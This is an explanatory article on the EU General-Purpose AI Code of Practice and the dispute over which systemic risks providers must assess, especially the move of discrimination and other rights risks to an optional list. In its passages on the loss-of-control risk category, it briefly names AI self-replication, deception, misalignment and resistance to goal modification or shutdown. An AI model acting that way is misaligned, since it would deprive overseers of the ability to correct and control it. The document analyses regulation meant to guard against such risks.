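# Fundamental rights and societal harms in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: the dispute over which risks providers must assess

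## What the AI Act asks of the most advanced models, and what the Code is for

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that their AI models comply with the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). Independent experts wrote the Code in 2024 and 2025, in a process run by the AI Office, the European Commission's body for supervising such models. Their third draft, from March 2025, named four risks that every company with one of the most advanced models would have to assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The experts put discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and other matters of rights and society on a second list, which critics called optional.

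The disagreement that followed was partly about priorities. It was also about law, because the AI Act already requires these companies to assess "systemic risks" and defines the term, and a voluntary code cannot amend a regulation.

### Models, systems and providers

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A model is a component of such a system. According to the European Commission's Q&A on the Act, a model becomes a system only once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses a GPT model to generate its replies. A recruitment firm's tool for ranking job applicants, built on the same model, would be another system.

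A model's provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The recruitment firm, which provides a system containing another company's model, is a downstream provider. Most of the Act concerns systems and sorts them by use, so software for law enforcement or border control can count as "high-risk" and carry its own duties. The rules for models apply to the model's provider whatever its customers build. A biased ranking of job applicants may therefore have causes in both the model and the tool, and two different companies may be responsible for them.

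A general-purpose AI model is one that displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many kinds of downstream system. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform downstream providers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source releases. The Act places further obligations only on providers of the most advanced models.

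### How a model enters the strictest class

Article 51 provides two ways for a model to be classified as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The ordinary way is to have high-impact capabilities, which under Article 3(64) means being at least as capable as the most advanced models so far. This standard rises as the best models improve, and it does not specify exactly what a model must be able to do.

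Since nobody can test a model before it exists, the legislators added training computation as a proxy for its capabilities. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training computation passes 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes computation as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data in the count. The usual rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. By that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters passes the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

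A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. The provider can contest the classification with evidence that the model does not match the most advanced models. Evidence of safeguards will generally not be enough, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still presents systemic risk, only at an acceptable level. The Commission also treats all versions that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as a single model, even if they have different brand names. The Act empowers the Commission to adjust the threshold as technology develops, and the Commission describes it as "currently under review".

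The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if it decides that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the top class. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for that decision. Five concern the model: its parameters, its training data, the computation used, its types of input and output, and its results in evaluations, including its autonomy and access to tools. The other two concern the number of registered end-users and the model's reach in the internal market, which the Commission must presume to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access.

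### The definition of systemic risk

Classification determines which providers have the extra duties, and what they must look for depends on Article 3(65), a long sentence that is easiest to read in parts.

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A systemic risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Much of the later argument is about the word "specific", which some read as excluding any risk that less advanced models also create.

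The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because the models harm, or can reasonably be expected to harm, fundamental rights, public security, safety, public health or society as a whole. Fundamental rights are those in the EU Charter, including non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression, and the definition gives them the same status as public security.

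Finally, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the model's provider through downstream providers to the people who use or encounter their products. If thousands of companies have built on a model, a flaw in it can appear in all their products at once.

A risk must meet all of these conditions to be systemic. A risk of damage to fundamental rights or public safety therefore qualifies only if it is also specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread along the value chain.

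### The examples in recital 110

The definition contains no examples, but recital 110 opens with several. Under the recital, systemic risks "include, but are not limited to" major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health and safety; negative effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security; and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

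The recital later gives a second, more technical list of risks, which the legislators credited to "international approaches" so far. It covers deliberate misuse and failures of human control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including lower barriers to developing weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; models that control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure; and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also includes harmful bias and discrimination "with risks to individuals, communities or societies"; disinformation and harm to privacy that threaten democratic values and human rights; and chain reactions that could affect a whole city or field of activity.

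Discrimination and democracy appear in both lists, but only the second includes privacy and mentions CBRN and cyber risks by name. The recital does not rank any of them.

A passage between the two lists describes what makes systemic risks larger or smaller. They "increase with model capabilities and model reach", and they can arise at any point in a model's life. Other factors include misuse, reliability, security, autonomy, the way a provider releases the model, and "model fairness". Recitals help courts interpret an EU law, but they cannot create duties or override its articles, so a provider's obligation has to come from the articles.

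### The duty to assess and mitigate

That obligation is in Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers in the strictest class to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". The risks may stem from a model's development, its release on the market or its use, so a provider must also consider what happens outside its own laboratory. The paragraph doesn't list specific risks or prescribe a method. It covers any risk that meets the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65).

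Providers must also evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission applies the Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems to models too. That definition covers deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and infringements of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A provider may therefore have to report a rights violation even if it was not required to assess that kind of risk in advance.

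Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission included threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, alongside cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The Commission listed these duties on 31 July 2026, when it announced that enforcement was about to begin. The article is a news agency's summary and omits CBRN risks altogether, so it is weak evidence of how the AI Office would apply the definition in a real case.

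### What the Code adds

A single sentence in a statute gives an engineering team little to work from, so Article 56 instructs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. Such a code should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including "the identification of the type and nature of the systemic risks at Union level". This is the legal basis for the Code's list of risks. The measures in a code must also be proportionate to the risks and reflect their severity and probability. Its drafters must take account of international approaches and the interests of everyone affected.

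The final Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers in the most strictly regulated class, and it turns Article 55 into a sequence of steps, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out. The provider first writes a framework that explains how it will manage systemic risks. For each model, it identifies the risks, builds scenarios of how harm could come about, runs evaluations, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with risk levels it defined beforehand, called tiers, and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report on this process. The work is expensive, and providers do it only for the risks they identify at the start, which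 is why the list of risks they must consider is disputed.

Providers that sign the Code can demonstrate compliance by adhering to it, because the Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have confirmed that it is adequate. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and says in its *General FAQ* on the Code that it will focus its enforcement on whether they keep their commitments. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of signing for that chapter, and a signatory can withdraw at any time.

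The Code gives providers less legal protection than a harmonised standard, a technical norm that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the Act. Under Article 55, a provider that follows a code of practice gets no such presumption, but it "may rely on" the code to demonstrate compliance until a standard exists.

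A company that declines to sign is still bound by the Act, because its duties come from Article 55. It must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission expects it to explain its measures, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's, and warns that the company may get more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI as signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

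The Commission can enforce the AI Act by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market, and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### The calendar and the chairs

The drafts appeared in November 2024, on 19 December 2024 and on 11 March 2025. Article 56 set 2 May 2025 as the deadline for a finished code, but the final text came out on 10 July. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that according to Cooley entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for models.

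About 1,000 stakeholders took part in the drafting, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), but the chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups wrote the text. Three of the groups dealt with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the group on identifying and assessing risks. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired the group on technical mitigation. Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on providers' internal risk management and governance.

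## What the third draft required for each kind of risk

The chairs cut the list of compulsory risks from six in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) to five in its *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and four in its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Each draft also listed further risks with weaker duties. The third draft was a consultation text and never took effect, but most of the later argument is about its wording.

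### Three versions of the list

In the table below, "compulsory" marks a risk that every signatory in the strictest class would have had to treat as systemic, and "further" marks a risk in the weaker group.

| Risk | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| CBRN | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
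| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory, as a separate entry | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Compulsory, including election interference | Compulsory, including election interference | Compulsory, with no mention of elections |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Further, as "risk to non-discrimination" |
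| Privacy | Further | Further | Further |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Further | Further |
| Democratic processes | Further, and partly under manipulation | Further, and partly under manipulation | Further |
| Major accidents | Further | Further | Further |
| Environment | Further | Further | Further |
| Duty for further risks | Signatories "may identify" them | Signatories "commit to considering" them | Signatories "shall" select them, on conditions |

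Assessing large-scale discrimination was compulsory until the third draft made it optional in March 2025. Secondary accounts disagree on the timing. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, write that the second draft labelled it optional. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, correctly write that the third draft made this change. Section 3.2 of the second draft, "Selected Systemic Risks", includes "Large-scale, illegal discrimination", and signatories would have committed to treating everything in that section as a systemic risk. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, which predates the third draft, also counts discrimination among the selected risks.

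The two-list structure that Torchio and Goodger describe in the second and third drafts dates from the first. That draft listed six compulsory risks, then allowed signatories to identify others, such as major accidents, large-scale privacy infringements, surveillance, and harm to democratic processes or fundamental rights. In December the chairs gave these further risks their own section. The third draft kept this structure but moved discrimination from the compulsory list to the optional one.

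The discrimination entry that the chairs removed covered model propensities, meaning a model's tendencies as opposed to its abilities, that cause illegal discrimination on a large scale. The second draft gave as examples the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions and the transfer of discriminatory patterns from one model to many downstream applications. The entry excluded intentional misuse.

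The entry on manipulation also changed. In December it covered risks to "fundamental rights or democratic values" and gave large-scale election interference as an example. In March the chairs redefined harmful manipulation as the targeted distortion of people's behaviour that leads them to decisions they would not otherwise have taken and causes significant harm on a large scale. The new examples were large-scale fraud, the manipulation of high-stakes decision makers, and the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics. Providers could still fit some election scenarios under this definition, but election interference was no longer listed as an example.

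The duty attached to the further risks also went through three versions. The second, in the December draft, was inconsistent. One section committed signatories to "considering" these risks, while the commitment on risk identification only invited them to draw on the list. MediaLaws found it unclear how a commitment to "treating" a risk as systemic would differ from a commitment to "considering" it. The chairs had chosen the compulsory risks in that draft using several considerations, including whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, and they encouraged signatories to use the same considerations when looking for others. The third draft, in March, used the stronger word "shall" but made this specificity a condition. A provider did not have to select a risk outside the four if the risk was not specific to high-impact capabilities.

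### How a provider had to select its risks

Measure II.3.1 of the third draft contains the selection procedure. A signatory had to start with the four named risks in Appendix 1.1 and select all of them, without asking whether its own model was likely to pose them. Besides harmful manipulation, these were:

- cyber offence, which covers large-scale and sophisticated attacks and includes automated discovery of software vulnerabilities;
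- CBRN risks, which cover attacks and accidents, and include models that significantly lower the barriers to developing such weapons; and
- loss of control, which covers autonomous models that people cannot oversee, and includes self-replication, deception and autonomous AI research.

A provider whose model was plainly poor at biology still had to select CBRN risks. It could then rule them out with a simple test, as long as the test was rigorous.

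The signatory next had to ask whether it could reasonably foresee that the model would pose "other systemic risks". For this it had to consult, "as appropriate", the second list in Appendix 1.2. That list follows the wording of Article 3(65) and has three parts:

- risks to public health, safety or public security, such as major accidents and risks to critical sectors or infrastructure;
- risks to fundamental rights, with freedom of expression, non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as examples; and
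- risks to society as a whole, including the environment, non-human welfare, financial stability, democratic processes, and illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content.

The second list therefore covered much more than rights. It even included major accidents, the first example of a systemic risk in recital 110. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique from the European arm of the Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), gets one detail wrong when it describes environmental risk as wholly absent from the draft. The third part of the list includes it.

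Appendix 1.3 listed six attributes of systemic risks to help providers choose which risks to assess: the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact, materialises quickly, compounds or cascades, is hard or impossible to reverse, and allows a few people or events to cause great harm. Providers were to consider these attributes, but a risk did not need to have all six.

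These characteristics still suit some risks better than others. A pandemic started with a model's help would have all of them. Discrimination in hiring usually builds up through separate decisions by many employers, so it may be significant in total without being fast or depending on a small group. The chairs' description in the first draft was more neutral. It allowed for risks that materialise gradually or suddenly and follow a linear or cascading course, and it included low-impact, high-probability harms alongside high-impact, low-probability ones. The list in the second draft already emphasised speed and irreversibility, but it also repeated the Act's references to reach and to effects on fundamental rights. Appendix 1.3 omits both, although Appendix 1.2 covers fundamental rights.

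Signatories could also consult Appendix 1.4, which listed sources of systemic risk: thirteen capabilities, nine propensities and thirteen contextual factors, such as a model's access to tools, release strategy and number of users. The propensities included discriminatory bias, a tendency to "hallucinate" and misalignment with human intent or values. Bias was therefore treated as a model property that could lead to systemic risk, but the provider decided whether discrimination was itself such a risk. Signatories could also weigh other evidence, such as experience with similar models, current research, and the views of experts and of groups likely to be affected.

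Finally, the signatory had to select the other risks it had foreseen, "provided that they are specific to the high-impact capabilities" of its model. Critics objected most to this condition. CDT describes the result as a two-stage test in which a model must first qualify for the strictest class, and the provider must then connect each risk outside the four to the model's most advanced capabilities.

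The draft gave little guidance on applying the condition. Appendix 1.3 only restated it, and Appendix 1.4 complicated it by separating capabilities from propensities. A provider could have argued that discriminatory bias, being a propensity, can never be specific to a capability. That argument is weak because the draft itself required providers to assess loss of control, which also depends on propensities, such as misalignment and resistance to goal modification.

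The condition could also undermine the reason for placing a model in the strictest class. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's model R1. Judging by DeepSeek's statements, R1 used too little computation to cross the Act's threshold, but the Commission could still designate it, for example because of its number of users. They argue that DeepSeek could then have signed the Code without having to address bias, harmful content or disinformation. This slightly overstates the point, since DeepSeek would have had to consider such risks and explain its selection. But a provider whose model was designated for its reach could have set a risk aside on the ground that it came from reach and not from advanced capabilities.

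### Whether the second list was optional

The second list can fairly be called optional in effect, though not in wording. Appendix 1.2 is headed "Other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks", but Measure II.3.1 uses the word "shall", so a signatory had to select a risk if it was foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

The critics took the word "optional" from elsewhere in the document. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues quote a note in which the chairs explain that they had made risk tiers, the predefined levels of risk, mandatory for the four named risks and "optional for other systemic risks". That note is about what happens after a risk has been selected. The critics have better support in a note under Appendix 1.2, where the chairs refer to "additional risks that providers may choose to assess and mitigate in the future", which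 is hard to reconcile with "shall".

In practice, the provider judged whether a risk was foreseeable and whether it was specific to high-impact capabilities, and nobody had to approve either judgment before the model went on sale. The third draft did require signatories to interpret the list in good faith, considering each risk's severity and probability, and to recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data were lacking. Under Measure II.8.3 they also had to explain their selection in the model report, including their efforts to find risks beyond the four. The AI Office would receive that report no later than the model's release, so it could question an omission, but probably only once the model was on the market.

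The preamble adds that gaps in the Code do not relieve a provider of its responsibility to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A signatory that wrongly left out a risk could therefore still have breached the Act, but it would have had a good defence if it had followed the procedure and written down a plausible reason for leaving the risk out.

CDT goes further and argues that the draft discouraged providers from assessing rights risks. Providers could assess more risks than the draft required, but each additional risk meant a good deal more work, and a provider that wanted to avoid that work had a ready-made reason to leave the risk out.

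### What followed from selection

Measure II.3.2 required providers to write at least one scenario for each selected risk. Each scenario had to describe the pathway to harm, meaning the chain of events through which the model's development, release or use could cause that harm. It also had to describe the sources of the risk, starting from those in Appendix 1.4. Providers had to take account of foreseeable misuse as well as ordinary use.

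Measure II.4.1 then required providers to estimate the level of risk, using those scenarios, state-of-the-art evaluations and other evidence. The estimate could be a number, such as the probability of a given loss in euros, or a description, for example that the model enables an expert to develop a particular new threat. Under the draft, numbers were preferable "where possible and appropriate", but providers could use qualitative estimates if numbers alone were inadequate.

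Either kind had to be comparable with the provider's acceptance criteria, the rules it had written in advance for deciding how much risk to tolerate. Measure II.1.2 required these criteria for every selected risk. If the result was acceptable, the provider had to consider whether to reduce the remaining risk before going ahead. If it was unacceptable, the provider had to add safeguards, withhold the model, or restrict or withdraw a model already on sale, then repeat the analysis before proceeding.

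For the four named risks, the acceptance criteria also had to contain measurable risk tiers. A provider could define these by a model's capabilities, its propensities, harmful outcomes or scenarios, or expected harm. At least one tier had to mark the point at which the risk became unacceptable, particularly without adequate safeguards. The chairs gave the example of a model that can fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at or below the cost of human experts. Before a model reached that tier, the provider in the example would need security at the fourth level of a scale from the research organisation RAND. The chairs said that security at that level did not yet exist.

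Providers also had to use best efforts to find quantitative indicators for the four risks, so that they could tell when a model was approaching a tier. Where a tier depended on a particular capability, they had to estimate when they would first develop a model with that capability.

| Requirement | The four named risks | A second-list risk that the provider selects | A second-list risk that the provider leaves out |
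|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Yes | Yes | No |
| Estimate of the level of risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Acceptance criteria | Yes | Yes | No |
| External assessment before release | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| Measurable tiers, one of them unacceptable | Yes | Provider's choice | No |
| Quantitative indicators | Best efforts | Provider's choice | No |
| Forecasts for capability-based tiers | Yes | Only if the provider sets such tiers | No |
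| Explanation in the model report | Yes | Yes | Only as part of explaining the selection |

The rule on tiers was new. The second draft would have required providers to set tiers for every risk they identified, and a proposed performance indicator had a target of 100% for the share of those risks with an unacceptable tier. A provider would have had to decide in advance what level of discrimination was too much and justify that decision. In March, the chairs dropped this requirement for risks outside the four, after stakeholders said tiers might not suit those risks.

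CDT considers the unacceptable tier one of the draft's best features, because it amounts to a red line, and regrets that it would not apply to rights. CDT is right about the tiers, but a provider that selected discrimination would still have needed acceptance criteria and would have had to hold back a model that failed them. Without tiers, the provider could have set a vaguer limit. Leaving a risk out at the selection stage therefore weakened protection much more than selecting it without tiers.

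The external assessment requirement also depended on whether a risk was selected. From 2 November 2025, independent assessors would have had to examine every selected risk before a new model's release. The main exception was for a model at least as safe as one already on the market that met certain conditions. A provider that could not find a qualified assessor would have had to account for the added uncertainty.

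The assessors started from the risks the provider had selected, and as CDT points out, nothing obliged them to look for risks the provider had missed or wrongly left out. Civil society groups make the same objection in a joint letter published by CDT (2025). They also warn that providers could refuse to give downstream companies information about risks the providers had not selected.

### Two models put through the procedure

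Suppose two companies sign the Code, each with a model in the most strictly regulated class. One model is very good at finding vulnerabilities in software. The other, when recruitment firms use it to rank job applicants, tends to place people who write in a regional or minority dialect below equally qualified applicants who don't.

The company with the vulnerability-finding model must select cyber offence for assessment because it is in Appendix 1.1. The company writes a scenario, perhaps one in which criminals use the model to find a flaw in widely used server software and write code that exploits it. It then tests the model on similar tasks in a closed environment. The share of tasks solved can serve as an indicator, and the company has already decided what result would put the model in an unacceptable tier. Independent assessors also examine the risk. If the model reaches that tier and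 the safeguards are inadequate, the company's own framework prohibits its release.

The company with the biased model must select the four named risks too, so it must test its model for cyber offence even if nobody expects a problem there. For discrimination, it must follow the rest of Measure II.3.1.

A provider should be able to foresee discrimination in hiring without much difficulty. Appendix 1.2 mentions non-discrimination, Appendix 1.4 mentions discriminatory bias and the number of users, and the provider can expect employers to use a general-purpose model to sort applications. It might argue that the effect is too small or too local to be systemic, but that is harder to defend if many recruitment tools run on the same model.

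The company can exclude the risk at the next step, when it asks whether the risk is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. It can argue that older and smaller models may rank applicants in the same way, so the bias does not come from capabilities that distinguish the most advanced models. Someone else could conclude the opposite from research cited by CDT, in which larger models became more prejudiced against African-American English even as they understood it better. But under the draft the company makes the decision, and its staff could find either answer reasonable.

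If the company decides that the risk is specific, it has to investigate it properly. It could submit pairs of applications that differ only in dialect and measure the gap in ranking. Under Measure II.4.8, its evaluations should match the expected context of use. The measure's example, testing in all major European languages and not just English, would be important here. The company would also have to consult people from the affected groups, or others who could represent them, where possible and relevant. It would need acceptance criteria and an external assessor, but not risk tiers.

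If the company decides that the risk is not specific, it does none of this. It explains its selection in the model report and releases the model. The company may never tell the recruitment firms about the bias, so they would have to find it themselves. Under the second draft, the company would have had no choice but to select discrimination as a risk and define an unacceptable level of it.

Some duties under the third draft would still apply after release. The company would have 15 days to report a rights violation involving its model as a serious incident, counted from when it learned of the violation. It would also have to update its model report if the incident undermined its earlier conclusion that the model was acceptably safe. Outside researchers could request access to study systemic risks, and might discover the bias that way. But these duties depend on somebody noticing the harm,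 and a rejected applicant may not, because they usually see only their own rejection.

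## The case for a short mandatory list

The chairs explained the shorter list in a note beneath it in the third draft, which the European Commission published. They wrote that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. They still considered some of the removed risks serious, but thought other rules dealt with them better. Their examples were the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act for online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act for the dominant companies known as gatekeepers.

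The first reason is a reading of Article 3(65). If that reading is correct, the chairs had little choice, because a code that explains how to comply with Article 55 cannot make providers assess risks that Article 55 does not cover. The appeal to other laws is about who should deal with a risk, so it could justify a short list even if the Act's definition is broader than the chairs believed.

In July 2025 the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for safety and security restated the legal reason more firmly. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition of the final text by one of the vice-chairs, includes their statement. They wrote that the "core component" of the Act's definition is that a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and they asked the Commission to say in its enforcement priorities that the duties apply only to such risks. They had also drafted the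 chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, and they warned that the computation threshold might soon catch hundreds of models. The explainer they published with the third draft had already described the safety section as relevant only to a "very small number of AI companies", in a heading linked from a position paper by the appliedAI Institute, a German research institute.

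The appeal to other laws justifies keeping some of the four remaining risks better than others. An employer that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity already breaks EU law, whoever built its software. But none of the laws in the chairs' note requires a company to check, before it releases a model, whether the model would help an amateur make a biological weapon or whether people could still shut it down. If the Code didn't require these checks, probably nothing else in EU law would. This is a strong argument for naming CBRN risks and loss of control. It works less well for harmful manipulation, because the AI Act separately bans certain manipulative AI systems, and the draft's definition of the risk refers to the Commission's guidelines on that ban. The chairs kept manipulation anyway, so the existence of another law cannot have been enough by itself to take a risk off the list.

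The chairs also regarded the list of four risks as provisional. They wrote that they had left room for other risks to avoid locking in "an inappropriately small set" at a time of high uncertainty. They recommended a review every two years, with a faster procedure for emergencies that threaten large-scale, irreversible harm. On this view, the AI Office could encourage a longer list once the evidence and testing methods had improved.

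### The cost of each additional risk

In their drafting plan, the chairs said a proportionate measure must be suitable and necessary for its purpose and must not impose an excessive burden. They added that commitments should be stricter for higher risk tiers and for "uncertain risks of severe harm". That phrase fits CBRN risks and loss of control well. Discrimination by software is much less uncertain, and a single instance does far less damage than a pandemic.

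Assessing a selected risk takes more work than it may seem. Evaluation results sent to the AI Office, for example, had to be as rigorous as a paper accepted by a major machine learning conference or a leading journal. The third draft required at least four risk assessments before a release. Appendix 1.2 gives twelve examples of other risks, and a company required to assess all of those as well would have had to complete sixteen. The chairs said they had tried to give providers guidance on finding risks while keeping the process "practical and feasible".

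*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission filed in the German parliament's lobby register, makes a related complaint about the draft as a whole. It says some provisions would use up "finite risk management resources" without clear added value.

Qualified people are also scarce. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, says that few people understand frontier AI and even fewer know how to manage its risks. The regulator has the same shortage. In their July statement, the chairs called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole, and described the existing staff as excellent but few and always working to urgent deadlines.

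None of these people was arguing specifically about discrimination, where the argument from cost is weaker. Keeping discrimination on the compulsory list would have added one assessment, not twelve. That assessment would also have needed mostly different experts, since someone who studies bias in hiring is not usually qualified to test whether a model can help with nerve agents. But it would still have used some of a provider's limited budget and the AI Office's limited time.

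### Whether anyone could set a threshold

Measurable tiers suit cyber offence well, because a company can count how many hacking tasks a model completes. Discrimination has no such obvious scale. The company would have to choose which groups to compare, in which languages and for which decisions, and then decide how large a gap is unacceptable, even though the same gap might be lawful in one setting and illegal in another. Harm to democracy is even harder to measure, because nobody can directly observe how many votes a model has changed.

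The final Code kept the third draft's distinction between the four listed risks and other risks. Its Measure 4.1 lets a provider use other acceptance criteria when tiers do not suit a risk, unless the risk is one of the four. Adding a risk to the short list therefore commits every provider to measuring it in tiers, which is a good reason to be careful about which risks to include.

It is a less convincing reason for letting providers skip a risk altogether. The chairs could have required providers to assess discrimination while allowing criteria other than tiers, as they did for risks that providers selected themselves. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil society's urgent warning*, the joint letter against the third draft, also cites a taxonomy of hazards from the engineering consortium MLCommons as proof that companies can identify such risks in practice. A taxonomy lists the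 hazards to look for, but it doesn't set the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

The measurability argument also fits poorly with the list the chairs chose. Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, accepts in its commentary *EU AI Act* (2025) that developers can measure and reduce cyber risks, but argues that they cannot yet do this for the other three risks on the list. For example, developers would have to decide for themselves what counts as "harmful" and as "manipulation", and their commercial interests might influence the answer.

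### Building on the companies' own frameworks

The chairs' explainer, as quoted in the joint letter, gave a more practical reason. The chairs wanted to "make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible" by adopting a kind of safety framework that "many companies are already using". A company that already tests for weapons risks could extend its existing procedure and would have less reason to refuse to sign, which matters a good deal because the Code is voluntary. The letter's signatories recognised the pressure to get companies to sign, but feared that the chairs were shrinking the Code to win as many signatures as possible.

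The explainer cited nine frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere, Amazon and xAI. In most of them, the company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it and says what safeguards it will need once a model reaches that threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, finds capability thresholds in nine company policies, including seven of those the chairs cited. The exceptions are NVIDIA and Cohere, whose frameworks put more emphasis on risks in particular domains and less on catastrophe. METR also wrote a sample framework for companies that draws on both the third draft and these common elements, so the two were compatible.

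The frameworks agreed much less about which risks to cover. The early OpenAI framework that the chairs cited tracked cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy, a list close to the chairs' four risks. Anthropic's had thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research, and Meta's dealt with cybersecurity and with chemical and biological weapons. No company's framework fully covered all four of the chairs' risks by July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

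This weakens the explainer's reason, because although companies already had the method, several would have had to add manipulation or another of the four mandatory risks. If the chairs were willing to ask for that, the fact that most frameworks did not cover discrimination was not a sufficient reason to leave it out.

The letter's signatories reply that the frameworks were the wrong model. By their account, only one of the nine seriously set out to address human rights and child sexual abuse material, and many, including Meta's and Google's, left out bias and discrimination. They do not name the exception, though NVIDIA's or Cohere's seems most likely, given METR's description. This partly supports the chairs, because it confirms that compulsory rights assessments would have required most companies to do something new. But companies wrote the frameworks voluntarily to manage dangers they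 had chosen, not to comply with the Act.

The frameworks had other weaknesses as a foundation for law. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, a paper for the Centre for European Policy, Küsters warns that the Code could merely legitimise what large American companies already did. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks, and seven got 0% on involving internal auditors. By contrast, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the final safety chapter went far beyond industry practice. Both views can be right, because the Code required much more rigour than the companies' frameworks while covering similar subjects.

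### What safety researchers liked about the list

Campos liked the four mandatory risks mainly because companies could no longer avoid them. He was speaking in August 2025 about the final Code, which kept the same four headings. Until then, he said, companies had been "cherry picking", with some covering persuasion or cyber risks and others not. He thought only Google DeepMind might have covered all the usual risks. He expected a shared minimum to force the weaker companies to catch up, and to make companies write down concrete scenarios of harm. Almost none except Meta had published such scenarios, and without them outsiders could hardly judge whether a threshold made sense.

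Campos has some stake in this approach, since SaferAI rates company frameworks and helped write one for the Emirati company G42. His argument is still good, but it supports a compulsory list more than a short one. If companies pick which risks to cover selectively when none are required, they will probably do the same with a second list that leaves the choice to them.

Two policy organisations that work on the safety of advanced AI, The Future Society and Pour Demain, objected to the third draft's division of risks. They signed the joint letter asking for fundamental rights and child protection to go back on the main list.

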